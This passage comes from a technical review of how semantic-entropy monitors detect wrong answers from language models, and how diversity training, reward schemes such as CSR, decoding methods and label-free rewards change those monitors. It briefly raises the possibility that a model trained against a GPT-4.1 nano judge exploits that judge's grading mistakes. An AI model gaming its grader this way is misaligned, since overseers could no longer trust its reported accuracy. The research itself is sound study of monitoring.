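Open questions are affected most because diversity objectives are designed for them. Lanchantin and colleagues want all high-reward answers to have similar probabilities. If a model achieved this, its semantic entropy would be 3 bits on a question with eight equally good answers, about twice that of the confabulation in the table, and 0 bits on a question with one right answer. The better the training works, the more suspicious a model's good answers to open questions will look.

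Diversity training can lower AUROC considerably on a mixed set of questions. Suppose a monitor gives every wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than every right one, so its AUROC is 1. Diversity training then raises the scores of 30% of the right answers, all to open questions, above those of every wrong answer. Each wrong answer now outranks only the other 70% of right answers, and the AUROC falls to 0.7, although the model has made no new mistakes.

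Other work on uncertainty has run into the same difficulty without diversity training. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which adds disagreement between models to disagreement within one, lists questions with several correct answers as a limitation. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) notes that scores based on answers can fail to distinguish an ambiguous question from a lack of knowledge. Its remedy is to have a model write out the possible readings of the question, group equivalent ones, and compute the entropy over the groups. An operator could use this score to identify ambiguous questions before applying a monitor. It would be less help with the wallet question, which is clear but has many reasonable shops as answers.

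### Calibration to human text

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) reports a trade-off between diversity and calibration, but it uses "calibration" in a different sense from the one that matters for a monitor.

They call a model p entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss on human text:

E over texts from the model [−log p(y)] = E over texts from people [−log p(y)].

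The left side measures how unpredictable the model's writing is, and the right side measures how badly the model predicts human writing. The model's text tends towards incoherence when the left side is larger and towards repetition when it is smaller. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss on human text, because a model can have a low loss only if it gives some probability to the full range of things people write.

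In tests on encyclopedia articles, stories and code, base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, had entropy that was too high and grew as the text got longer. An unlikely token makes further unlikely tokens more probable. Larger models did only slightly better on ordinary text. At the rate of improvement for the newer model families, reducing the error on text by a factor of ten would take roughly 50 million times the scale.

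Lowering the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced the excess entropy but increased the loss on human text. Instruction tuning did the same, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which both fixes bring entropy closer to the log loss, at least at first, by giving up some of the range of human writing.

Entropy calibration doesn't depend on whether answers are true. Suppose 90% of people who write about a topic repeat a misconception, and a model also repeats it 90% of the time. Its entropy and log loss are both 0.47 bits, so it is perfectly entropy calibrated, yet it has 90% semantic confidence in a false answer. Entropy calibration is also an average over whole texts, so too much entropy in one place can cancel out too little in another. It counts differences in wording as much as differences in meaning. These properties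 are why Nakkiran and colleagues could find base models well calibrated on short factual answers while Cao and colleagues find them badly calibrated on long passages.

The trade-off is avoidable in theory, even in their sense. Earlier theoretical work showed that a suitable sequence temperature would calibrate entropy without increasing the log loss, but computing it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that an approximation can achieve the same result in a reasonable number of steps. It adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how much entropy would follow if the model chose it. The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict that future entropy accurately. The procedure is still impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position.

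## Does training for varied wording make errors easier to detect?

Training on paraphrases is meant to change only how a model words its answers, so in theory it should not affect semantic entropy. Li and colleagues nevertheless used it to improve a monitor. In their pilot, about 12% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's wrong SQuAD answers were identical in all ten runs, and they hoped a model trained to vary its wording would stop repeating such errors. After the training, semantic entropy detected errors better on average. But about half of the improvement also appeared after ordinary fine-tuning, and some of the rest may come from changes in which answers were wrong.

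### Two kinds of training data

The SFT version, "diverse SFT", pairs each question with up to nine phrasings of the right answer. A language model receives the question, the reference answer and every phrasing written so far, and writes one more with the same meaning. The temperature rises from 0.7 to 1.1 as the set grows, to encourage later phrasings to differ more. A language model then judges the set, and Li and colleagues discard all of it if any answer contradicts the others or names a different thing. The model being fine-tuned trains on each surviving phrasing with the usual cross-entropy loss. The control is standard SFT without the paraphrases.

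In the DPO version, each training answer is a list. The preferred list contains varied phrasings of the right answer, and the rejected list contains near copies of it. Both lists are correct, so the comparison teaches the model about variety rather than facts. But it rewards variety within a single output, and a monitor compares separate outputs, so the training helps a monitor only if its effect carries over to separate outputs. The researchers also tried diverse SFT followed by diverse DPO.

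The study trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, using up to 10,000 examples for SFT and 1,000 for DPO. It tested the models on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a subset of Natural Questions. For each question, it treated one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.05 as the model's answer and computed semantic entropy from nine more sampled at 0.8.

### Why would paraphrases scatter wrong answers?

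One SQuAD question is about the colour of the Denver Broncos' uniforms in Super Bowl 50, which was white. Before training, the model answered "Orange" all nine times, giving a semantic entropy of zero. After training, its nine answers included deep blue, black and gold, silver and white, and silver and gold. These answers form six clusters when grouped by colour, and their semantic entropy is 2.50 bits out of a possible 3.17, high enough that almost any monitor would flag them.

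The low-temperature answer also changed, from orange to crimson, and none of the nine new samples was orange. So the example doesn't show that the model had hidden uncertainty about orange. Training replaced one fixed wrong answer with various invented ones, so the error a monitor can now catch is different from the original.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers a plausible mechanism. Fine-tuning data usually include some facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. The model can't easily work out the answers to questions about these facts, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions tend to have. Kang and colleagues call the resulting answer a "blind guess" and argue that models give one whenever a question is unfamiliar.

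They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were B half the time and C the other half. On familiar test questions, the model still favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C. By analogy, a model that doesn't know what the Broncos wore would guess some combination of colours, while a model that knows the answer would keep giving it.

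This mechanism needs unfamiliar questions but not paraphrases, so standard SFT should trigger it too. Paraphrases may add to the effect. If a model always opens with "Orange", its answer is fixed at the first token. If it sometimes opens with "The Broncos' attire" or "Silver", those openings may lead to different answers when the model hasn't learned the colour well. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* is consistent with this account. It found a much stronger link between token entropy and semantic diversity after fine-tuning, and the result held under several embedding models and measures of diversity. But neither study tested the explanation on models trained with paraphrases.

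Correct answers also vary more after training. When asked what substance can be electrolysed to produce oxygen and hydrogen, the original model answered "Water" every time. The trained model's samples included "Water solution", "Water molecules" and "Distilled water electrolyzed yields pure oxygen and hydrogen gases", and its low-temperature answer became "Water electrolyte pair". Li and colleagues present this as a change in wording but not in meaning. However, a strict entailment test would probably split these answers into several clusters, and the new low-temperature answer is worse than the original.

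Token entropy rose on correct answers too. The token-entropy threshold that accepts 80% of correct SQuAD answers was 1.28 after standard SFT and 1.68 after diversity training. Semantic entropy also rose overall, so diversity training can make errors easier to detect only if it raises semantic entropy more on wrong answers than on correct ones.

### What happened to AUROC

| Model | Questions | Original model | Standard SFT | Diverse SFT | Diverse DPO | Diverse SFT + DPO |
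| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.761 | 0.772 |
| Mistral | SQuAD | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.710 | 0.698 | 0.755 |
| Mistral | NQ-Open | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| LLaMA | TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.810 |
| LLaMA | SQuAD | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.749 |
| LLaMA | NQ-Open | 0.676 | 0.745 | 0.711 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
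| Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.839 |
| Qwen | SQuAD | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.715 | 0.747 |
| Qwen | NQ-Open | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Average | | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

Diverse SFT combined with DPO scored higher than both the original model and standard SFT in all nine cases. Diverse SFT alone scored lower than standard SFT in two cases, by 0.039 for Mistral on SQuAD and by 0.034 for LLaMA on NQ-Open. The largest gain was Qwen's on TriviaQA, from 0.732 to 0.839, but standard SFT alone achieved about two-thirds of that gain, reaching 0.803.

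Most of the individual differences are too small to mean much. Every accuracy figure in the paper is a multiple of 1/400, so each test seems to have used about 400 questions. With that many questions, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.025. The original Qwen model's TriviaQA score also differs within the paper, from 0.732 in the main results to 0.766 in the comparison with other detectors. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) measured similar variation for another 7-billion-parameter model, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04 on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions.

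Averages over nine cases are steadier than individual results. The combined method's average gain of 0.049 over the original models is unlikely to be chance. Its lead of 0.025 over standard SFT is suggestive but not conclusive, and diverse SFT's lead of about 0.01 could easily be noise.

Li and colleagues also set a threshold for each model that let through 80% of right answers, then counted the errors that got through with them. On NQ-Open, these missed errors came to 33.7% before diverse SFT and 19.0% after it. On SQuAD, they came to 30.3% before and 22.4% after. They describe these figures as percentages of wrong answers, but that is hard to reconcile with their AUROCs. A monitor that flags 81% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.805, even if we ignore differences in score within the flagged and unflagged groups. In the main results, diverse SFT reached at most 0.740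 on NQ-Open.

The numbers fit better if they are percentages of all answers. In that case, the monitor missed nearly half of the errors on NQ-Open before the training and a little over a quarter after it. The improvement is large under either interpretation.

### How much does ordinary fine-tuning explain?

Standard SFT raised AUROC in eight of the nine cases and accounts for half of the combined method's average gain. This improvement is reasonable to expect because all three models were chat models, which ordinary post-training often makes overconfident. Training them again on questions and answers with cross-entropy loss may reduce that overconfidence, since Nakkiran and colleagues' theory links this loss to semantic calibration.

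Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of repair directly in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned preference-trained models on questions from a particular field with the correct answers. Their methods cut the ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. Fine-tuning greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers and slightly increased confidence in right ones, which should also help a monitor rank right answers above wrong ones. However, they used multiple-choice questions and read confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, so they did not test semantic entropy.

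The comparison between standard and diverse training isn't perfectly controlled either. The combined method includes a round of training that standard SFT lacks, and no version follows standard SFT with an ordinary round of DPO. The limit of 10,000 SFT examples may also matter. If each phrasing counts as an example, diverse SFT can cover at most about 1,100 questions with nine phrasings each, while standard SFT can cover up to 10,000. The two models would then differ in how many facts they saw as well as in how many phrasings they saw of each.

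The best evidence that the diversity itself helps comes from DPO, which raised LLaMA's AUROC by 0.038 to 0.070 on the three question sets while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. This gain is hard to attribute to new knowledge, since both lists in each preference pair contain correct answers. But Mistral's AUROC changed by between −0.010 and +0.016, which is well within the noise.

### Training also changes the answers

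Both kinds of SFT made the models less accurate on TriviaQA, and standard SFT usually did more harm:

| Model | Original model | Standard SFT | Diverse SFT | Diverse DPO | Diverse SFT + DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 66.3% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 69.0% | 61.5% |
| LLaMA | 69.3% | 55.5% | 60.8% | 69.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen | 58.8% | 48.0% | 51.8% | 58.8% | 52.8% |

The diversity-promoting methods changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points on SQuAD and NQ-Open, where the original models answered only 25% to 33% of questions correctly.

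Some of the loss on TriviaQA could come from the scoring. An answer counts as correct if it matches the reference exactly or if a classifier classifies it as entailed by the reference. "Water" does not entail "Distilled water electrolysis", so a wordier answer can fail even when its main point is correct. But scoring can't explain all of the loss, because standard SFT doesn't train on paraphrases and still lost more accuracy than diverse SFT in all three models.

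The lost accuracy offsets part of the benefit of better detection. LLaMA got 123 of 400 TriviaQA questions wrong before diverse SFT and 157 after it. The share of errors the monitor misses would have to fall by 22% just to keep the number of missed errors the same.

AUROC can also rise because accuracy falls, even if the uncertainty signal doesn't improve. Suppose four right answers have semantic entropies of 0, 0, 0 and 1.5 bits, and two wrong ones have 1.0 and 1.6. The AUROC is 0.88. If training turns the right answer at 1.5 bits into a wrong one and changes no entropies, the AUROC rises to 1, because what was a false alarm now counts as a detected error. This can't explain every gain in the DPO results, since AUROC rose for LLaMA and Qwen on TriviaQA without a loss of accuracy.

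Training can change both the model's answers and its uncertainty signal, so we need to hold the answers fixed to isolate the effect on the signal. Li and colleagues did this with a transfer test, which used the trained model's semantic entropy to predict whether the original model's answers were wrong. The table compares the AUROC of the trained model's semantic entropy with the AUROC of the original model's own.

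| Model | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 0.745 → 0.637 | 0.708 → 0.616 | 0.657 → 0.710 |
| LLaMA | 0.778 → 0.703 | 0.705 → 0.665 | 0.676 → 0.668 |
| Qwen | 0.732 → 0.744 | 0.692 → 0.718 | 0.715 → 0.768 |

The trained model did better than the original model judging itself in only four of nine cases, and its average was lower (0.692 versus 0.712). Training helped on every question set for Qwen but on none for LLaMA. For Mistral and LLaMA, much of the gain in the main results therefore seems to depend on scoring the trained model against its own new answers.

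Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the training creates a general uncertainty signal, because the AUROCs are well above 0.5. Exceeding 0.5 is weak evidence for this, because questions that are hard for a model before fine-tuning tend to be hard for it afterwards, so almost any related model's disagreement would predict some of its errors. A fairer test would compare the trained model with one given standard SFT, or with an unrelated model. An unrelated model might also detect errors well, since Tan and colleagues found that models from different families rarely share consistent errors.

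The transfer setup could still be useful because an operator could answer users with the original model and sample from the trained one only to measure uncertainty, which would avoid the loss of accuracy. Based on these figures, this would be worth doing for Qwen but not for LLaMA.

### Right answers that look uncertain

NQ-Open was the hardest set for the original Mistral and LLaMA models, and Li and colleagues blame questions with several acceptable answers. Their examples show several different causes of high scores on answers that they had marked as right:

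- Mistral's answers about American society after the Second World War nearly all mention prosperity or economic growth. They differ in the details they add, such as the growth of the suburbs or the rise of the middle class, and an entailment test can split them for that reason.
- Asked for the name of the border between India and Pakistan, Mistral sometimes gave the Line of Control, which runs through Kashmir, and sometimes added the International Border elsewhere. The reference answer is "International Border", so some samples were incomplete.
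- Asked where hydrogen peroxide comes from in the body, LLaMA variously named enzymes, neutrophils, phagocytes and catalase. Catalase is an enzyme that breaks hydrogen peroxide down, so part of this disagreement was a fair warning.

Better grouping of answers would help most with the first example and less with the other two, where the samples differ in substance. The paper doesn't say whether these answers came from models before or after diversity training, so the examples don't show that the training causes false alarms. All three diversity-promoting methods raised AUROC on NQ-Open for every model.

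### Getting variety without retraining

An operator can also make samples more varied by changing the decoding method, which is how the software draws them. This doesn't change the model's weights and needn't change its normal answers. If it worked as well as fine-tuning, there would be little reason to accept a less accurate model.

Across the nine cases, raising the temperature didn't improve the original models' average AUROC, which was 0.712 at a temperature of 0.8, 0.710 at 1.0, and 0.704 at 1.2 with 12 samples instead of nine. The trained models scored 0.053 higher than the originals at 1.0 and 0.059 higher at 1.2. These leads are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues reported whichever of their three methods did best in each case and left out standard SFT. The leads also vary widely. For Qwen on SQuAD, the lead fell from 0.164 at a temperature of 1.0 to 0.011 at 1.2.

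Temperature can matter more in other settings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) found that, for models that call software tools, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 improved AUROC by up to 0.04, but even higher temperatures undid the gain. Drawing 30 samples instead of 10 added 0.01 to 0.03.

Nucleus sampling was a stronger alternative to training. On SQuAD, it raised the original Mistral's AUROC from 0.653 to 0.739, more than three-quarters of the way to the best trained version's 0.765. On NQ-Open, it raised Qwen's from 0.699 to 0.727, compared with 0.774 after training. Nucleus sampling discards unlikely tokens, which normally reduces variety, although Li and colleagues class it as a way to add diversity. If these gains are real, they may come from removing stray answers rather than adding disagreement.

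The other method they compared against, diverse beam search, comes from *Diverse Beam Search* (2016). Ordinary beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones, which are often nearly identical. The diverse version divides the partial answers into groups and rewards each group for differing from the others. With a moderate reward, it lowered AUROC in three of four tests and raised it in one. With a stronger reward, it scored 0.733 for Qwen on NQ-Open and 0.729 for Mistral on SQuAD, about the same as nucleus sampling.

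Beam search may deserve a better test than Li and colleagues gave it, because they do not describe weighting each answer in their beam baseline by its probability. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting because beam search returns each answer once, however likely it is. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Melbourne", the right answer, 7%. Counting five different beams equally would make the model look completely undecided.

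With this weighting, beam search improved most of the uncertainty scores that Fadeeva and colleagues tested on six models, and never worsened the average across question sets. It helped most with short answers, because 30% to 50% of ordinary samples were duplicates when answers were two to four tokens long.

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, steer samples apart by meaning instead, developing an idea from *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024). While the model writes a new answer, an entailment classifier compares each possible continuation with the earlier answers. The method then adjusts the score of every candidate token:

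log q = log p − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier answer),

where p is the model's own probability, q is the adjusted probability before rescaling, and λ sets the strength of the push. Afterwards, each finished answer gets a weight of p/q, computed over the whole text, so that answers produced mainly by the steering count for little.

On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, steering raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA from 0.79 to 0.84, while a temperature of 2 and diverse beam search each lowered it to 0.70. Diversity training raised the same model's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.778 to at most 0.816, though the two studies used different numbers of samples and different tests of correctness. Steering is slow because the model has to write its answers one after another and the classifier has to check many unfinished ones. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

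Steering differs from fine-tuning because its samples are reweighted. Suppose a model answers "Orange" 99.9% of the time and "Blue" 0.1% of the time, and steering makes half of the samples blue. After reweighting, blue still counts for only about 0.1%, and the semantic entropy is about 0.01 bits. That is more informative than ten identical samples, since it can distinguish a 99.9% answer from a 99.99% one, but it is still very low. Steering measures the model's existing distribution more precisely, while diversity training changes the distribution and so could turn nine answers of "Orange" into six different colour schemes.

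Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, come closer to changing the model itself, though they do not train it. They add a small amount of random noise to its internal activations, with fresh noise for each sample, and check whether the answer stays the same. This could change an answer that the model always gives without noise. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the noise raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA from 0.757 to 0.772. With a similar entropy score on six models, AUROC gains were between 0 and 0.02 on TriviaQA and between 0.02 and 0.07 on GSM8K. Accuracy did not fall for Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, the only case where Liu and colleagues report it with and without noise.

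These improvements are mostly smaller than those from diversity training, but the TriviaQA test used 18,669 questions, so the estimates are much more precise. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with steering or noise.

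## Can a model be trained so that only its wrong answers disagree?

A model can be trained this way to a useful extent if the training questions come with correct answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the same comparisons that a sampling-based monitor makes. A right answer scores higher when more of the other samples agree with it, and a wrong answer scores higher when fewer do. The method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.06 to 0.09 on three chat models. Unlike training on paraphrases, CSR checks whether the model's own answers are right.

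### The reward

CSR adds a second reward to RLVR and uses GRPO, which reinforces samples that score above their group's average. For each training question, the model writes eight answers. A judge model, GPT-4.1 nano, marks each one right or wrong against the reference answer and compares all 28 pairs for meaning. Let Q be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the share of the other seven samples that agree with it. The calibration reward is

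Q p + (1 − Q)(1 − p).

Yu and colleagues start from a cross-entropy between two yes-or-no facts: whether a pair of samples agrees, and whether the first of them is right. They clip agreement to lie between ε and 1 − ε, so each comparison contributes log(1 − ε) if the two facts match and log ε if they don't. The average over the other seven samples is

log ε + log((1 − ε)/ε) × [Q p + (1 − Q)(1 − p)].

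In training, they keep only the part in square brackets, which lies between 0 and 1. The total reward for a sample is then Q + λ[Q p + (1 − Q)(1 − p)], where λ is the weight of the calibration reward.

Suppose that, asked for the capital of Canada, a model answers "Ottawa" three times, "Toronto" four times and "Montreal" once.

| Answer | Share of other samples that agree | Calibration reward | Total at λ = 0.8 | Total at λ = 1.2 |
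| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ottawa (3 samples) | 2/7 | 0.29 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| Toronto (4 samples) | 3/7 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Montreal (1 sample) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The group's average total reward is 0.79 at λ = 0.8 and 1.00 at λ = 1.2. Training therefore makes "Ottawa" more likely and "Toronto" less likely. It also makes "Montreal" more likely, very slightly at λ = 0.8 and clearly at λ = 1.2. Plain RLVR would give both wrong cities zero reward and make both less likely. CSR breaks up the wrong majority partly by making other wrong answers more likely.

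"Montreal" would score higher than "Ottawa" if λ exceeded 1.4, which doesn't happen here because Yu and colleagues raise λ only from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. But the threshold depends on how many samples are right. If n of the eight samples are right, a wrong answer that appears only once scores higher than the right answer when λ exceeds 7/(8 − n), which is 1.17 for two right answers and 1 for one. The S-shaped schedule raises λ past 1 halfway through training and past 1.17 about three-quarters of the way through. Late training can therefore favour a wrong answer that appears only once over the right one on questions that the model rarely gets right.

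The calibration reward can't be used alone, and the paper's Proposition 1 shows why. The group's average calibration reward, without the constants, is

α p_C + (1 − α)(1 − p_W),

where α is the share of samples that are right, p_C is the average agreement rate of the right samples, and p_W is that of the wrong ones. In the example this is 0.375 × 0.29 + 0.625 × 0.66, or 0.52. Eight matching right answers score the maximum of 1, but so do eight wrong answers that all differ. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on the calibration reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples. AUROC then swung between 0.84 and 0.99, which means little with so few right answers to rank.

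CSR also can't introduce disagreement when the model always gives the same wrong answer. If all eight samples are "Toronto", each gets a total reward of zero, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. If the model gives a different answer 5% of the time, about a third of the groups contain one, and training can reinforce it.

### What happened to error detection

Yu and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 10,000 HotpotQA questions. They tested each model on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions and 1,000 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. They gave the models no supporting passages and computed semantic entropy from 16 samples per question. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy.

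| Model | Questions | Untouched model | RLVR | CSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | HotpotQA | 0.705 | 0.809 | 0.913 |
| Llama | Other three sets | 0.762 | 0.753 | 0.808 |
| Llama | All four | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | 0.841 | 0.837 | 0.926 |
| Qwen | Other three sets | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.848 |
| Qwen | All four | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | HotpotQA | 0.775 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
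| Mistral | Other three sets | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.783 |
| Mistral | All four | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

RLVR barely affected how well semantic entropy ranked right and wrong answers, changing the four-set average by +0.020, −0.005 and +0.004. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training on a right-or-wrong reward often degrades calibration. Yu and colleagues also found some degradation, with RLVR increasing calibration error by 9% on average on the three sets outside the training data. They used short LoRA runs on models that had already been post-trained, so much of the narrowing could have happened earlier.

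An average can hide damage on individual questions. For the NQ-Open question of who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric, the correct answer is Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court. The original Llama model named the comedian George Carlin in ten of 16 samples and three other people in the rest, for a semantic entropy of 1.50 bits. After RLVR, all 16 samples named Carlin, so the entropy was zero. After CSR, the samples named eleven different people, none of them Harlan, and the entropy was 3.15 bits. CSR made the confabulation easier to spot, whereas RLVR turned it into a consistent error. Yu and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often either change occurs.

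CSR also improved calibration. Yu and colleagues convert semantic entropy (SE), measured in nats, into a confidence score using e^(−SE). The average ECE of this score was 0.17 to 0.26 in the original models and 0.11 to 0.13 with CSR. CSR had a higher average AUROC than two methods that train a model to state its confidence, though on Mistral it led the better of them by only 0.002.

The improvement comes with a smaller gain in accuracy on HotpotQA than RLVR gives. RLVR raised Llama's accuracy from 18.8% to 30.8%, while CSR raised it to 27.0%. Qwen's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.5% with RLVR and 24.4% with CSR, and Mistral's rose from 24.6% to 30.7% with RLVR and 29.8% with CSR. Neither method changed accuracy much on the other sets.

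One way to judge whether a better monitor makes up for slightly lower accuracy is to let the model answer only the questions it is most confident about, measure the share it gets right, and average that share over every possible cut-off. By this measure, CSR scored 0.636 on Llama, compared with 0.622 for RLVR and 0.569 for the original model. CSR also scored higher than RLVR on Qwen (0.555 against 0.507) and Mistral (0.639 against 0.599). The lost accuracy therefore cancels a good part of the benefit on Llama and less of it on the other two.

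Monitoring also requires fewer samples. With eight samples per HotpotQA question, the CSR version of Llama had an AUROC of about 0.90, while the original model reached only 0.74 with 32.

### How far does the improvement extend?

Yu and colleagues ran each training method once per model and reported no error bars. With 4,000 test questions per model, sampling error in the four-set average is probably around 0.01, so CSR's gains are too large to be noise in the test questions. How much those gains would vary between training runs is unknown.

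The paper counts a question as right if at least half of its 16 samples are right, which makes all the AUROCs look better than they would in many other studies. For example, if seven samples say "Ottawa" and nine name nine other cities, the question counts as wrong even though the most common answer is right, and its high entropy counts as a success for the monitor. The same rule applies to all three versions of a model, but it could still favour CSR a little, because scattering the samples can move a question from the right group to the wrong one.

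The largest gain in the table, Llama's rise in AUROC from 0.705 to 0.913, may come partly from eliminating refusals such as "I don't know". Refusals made up 12.6% of Llama's HotpotQA samples before training, 5.3% after RLVR and 0.1% after CSR. Yu and colleagues mark refusals as wrong. If a model refuses a question in all 16 samples, its semantic entropy is zero, so it counts as confidently mistaken, although no user would be misled. Qwen and Mistral almost never refused, and their AUROCs still rose by 0.08 to 0.10.

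The reward also directly causes the loss of refusals. Eight refusals agree and score zero, while eight different wrong guesses each receive the full calibration reward. A developer who wants a model to refuse questions it can't answer correctly would have to treat refusals separately, or training will teach it to guess instead.

Because GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers in both training and testing, a model could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Yu and colleagues partly address this by measuring agreement by shared words instead of using the judge. By that measure, average AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.799 for Llama and from 0.756 to 0.843 for Qwen. Mistral improved only from 0.666 to 0.692, barely above RLVR's 0.689. They still used the judge to determine which answers were right, so this check doesn't rule out that a model exploited mistakes in that grading.

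They also trained with word overlap instead of having the judge compare meanings, which removes 28 of the 36 judge calls per training question. These models were about as well calibrated, but their average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.06 lower. Qwen's AUROC was 0.15 lower on MS MARCO, where answers are full sentences that can be worded in many ways.

Gains were generally smaller on question sets not used in training. For Llama, AUROC rose by 0.21 on HotpotQA but by only 0.05 on the other three sets. For Mistral, it rose by 0.10 and 0.05, and for Qwen by about 0.08 on both. The transfer to new sets is encouraging because the model had to vary its answers to questions on which it had never been marked wrong in training. It presumably learned something like "guess widely when the question is unfamiliar", which fits Kang and colleagues' account of blind guesses. But all four sets consist of short factual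 questions, so the new questions were fairly similar to the training ones.

Results for larger models were mixed. On Qwen3-14B, the usual weights reduced accuracy, so Yu and colleagues lowered λ to between 0.5 and 0.7. AUROC on the three other sets still rose from 0.745 to 0.803. On Qwen3-32B, with the usual weights, AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.902 on HotpotQA but only from 0.796 to 0.808 on the other sets. One run isn't enough to show that transfer weakens with model size, but it is a reason to test transfer on larger models before relying on it.

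CSR adds little when the model can read the answer in a passage. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the supporting text for questions from HotpotQA and two similar datasets. The monitor's average AUROC was 0.713 for the original model, 0.780 after RLVR and 0.789 after CSR, so ordinary RLVR produced almost all of the improvement.

### Rewarding agreement without labels

CSR needs a reference answer for every training question. Other methods don't, because they assume that the model's most common answer is probably right. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 answers to a question, treat the most common one as the label, and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each answer a reward equal to the share of sampled answers in its semantic cluster. They call this Entropy Minimized Policy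 Optimization (EMPO) because it directly reduces semantic entropy.

Here are the rewards that each method would give the eight answers about Canada:

| Answer | RLVR | CSR at λ = 1.2 | EMPO | TTRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ottawa (3 samples) | 1 | 1.34 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Toronto (4 samples) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Montreal (1 sample) | 0 | 1.20 | 0.13 | 0 |

The EMPO reward for "Ottawa" is below the average of 0.41. Both label-free methods make only "Toronto" more likely, which is the one answer CSR makes less likely.

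TTRL and EMPO nevertheless greatly improve accuracy in mathematics. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. EMPO raised the same model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% it reached when trained by GRPO with the correct answers.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training on a wrong majority answer need not entrench it, because every update changes weights that all questions share. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong majority therefore does little harm unless the errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction. In five models, they found that the errors mostly cancelled out. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, a Qwen3-4B base model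 had a correct majority on 13 of the 66 hard held-out problems where its majority had initially been wrong.

However, a model can become more accurate and still be overconfident. The average majority-vote reward is the average share of samples that give the most common answer, which is the model's average semantic confidence. Wilson and colleagues tracked the gap between this reward and the accuracy of individual samples. The gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 under majority-vote training but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 under training with correct labels. They didn't present this as a study of calibration, and it covers one model over 20 steps, but it suggests that agreement among the label-free model's samples was growing faster than their accuracy.

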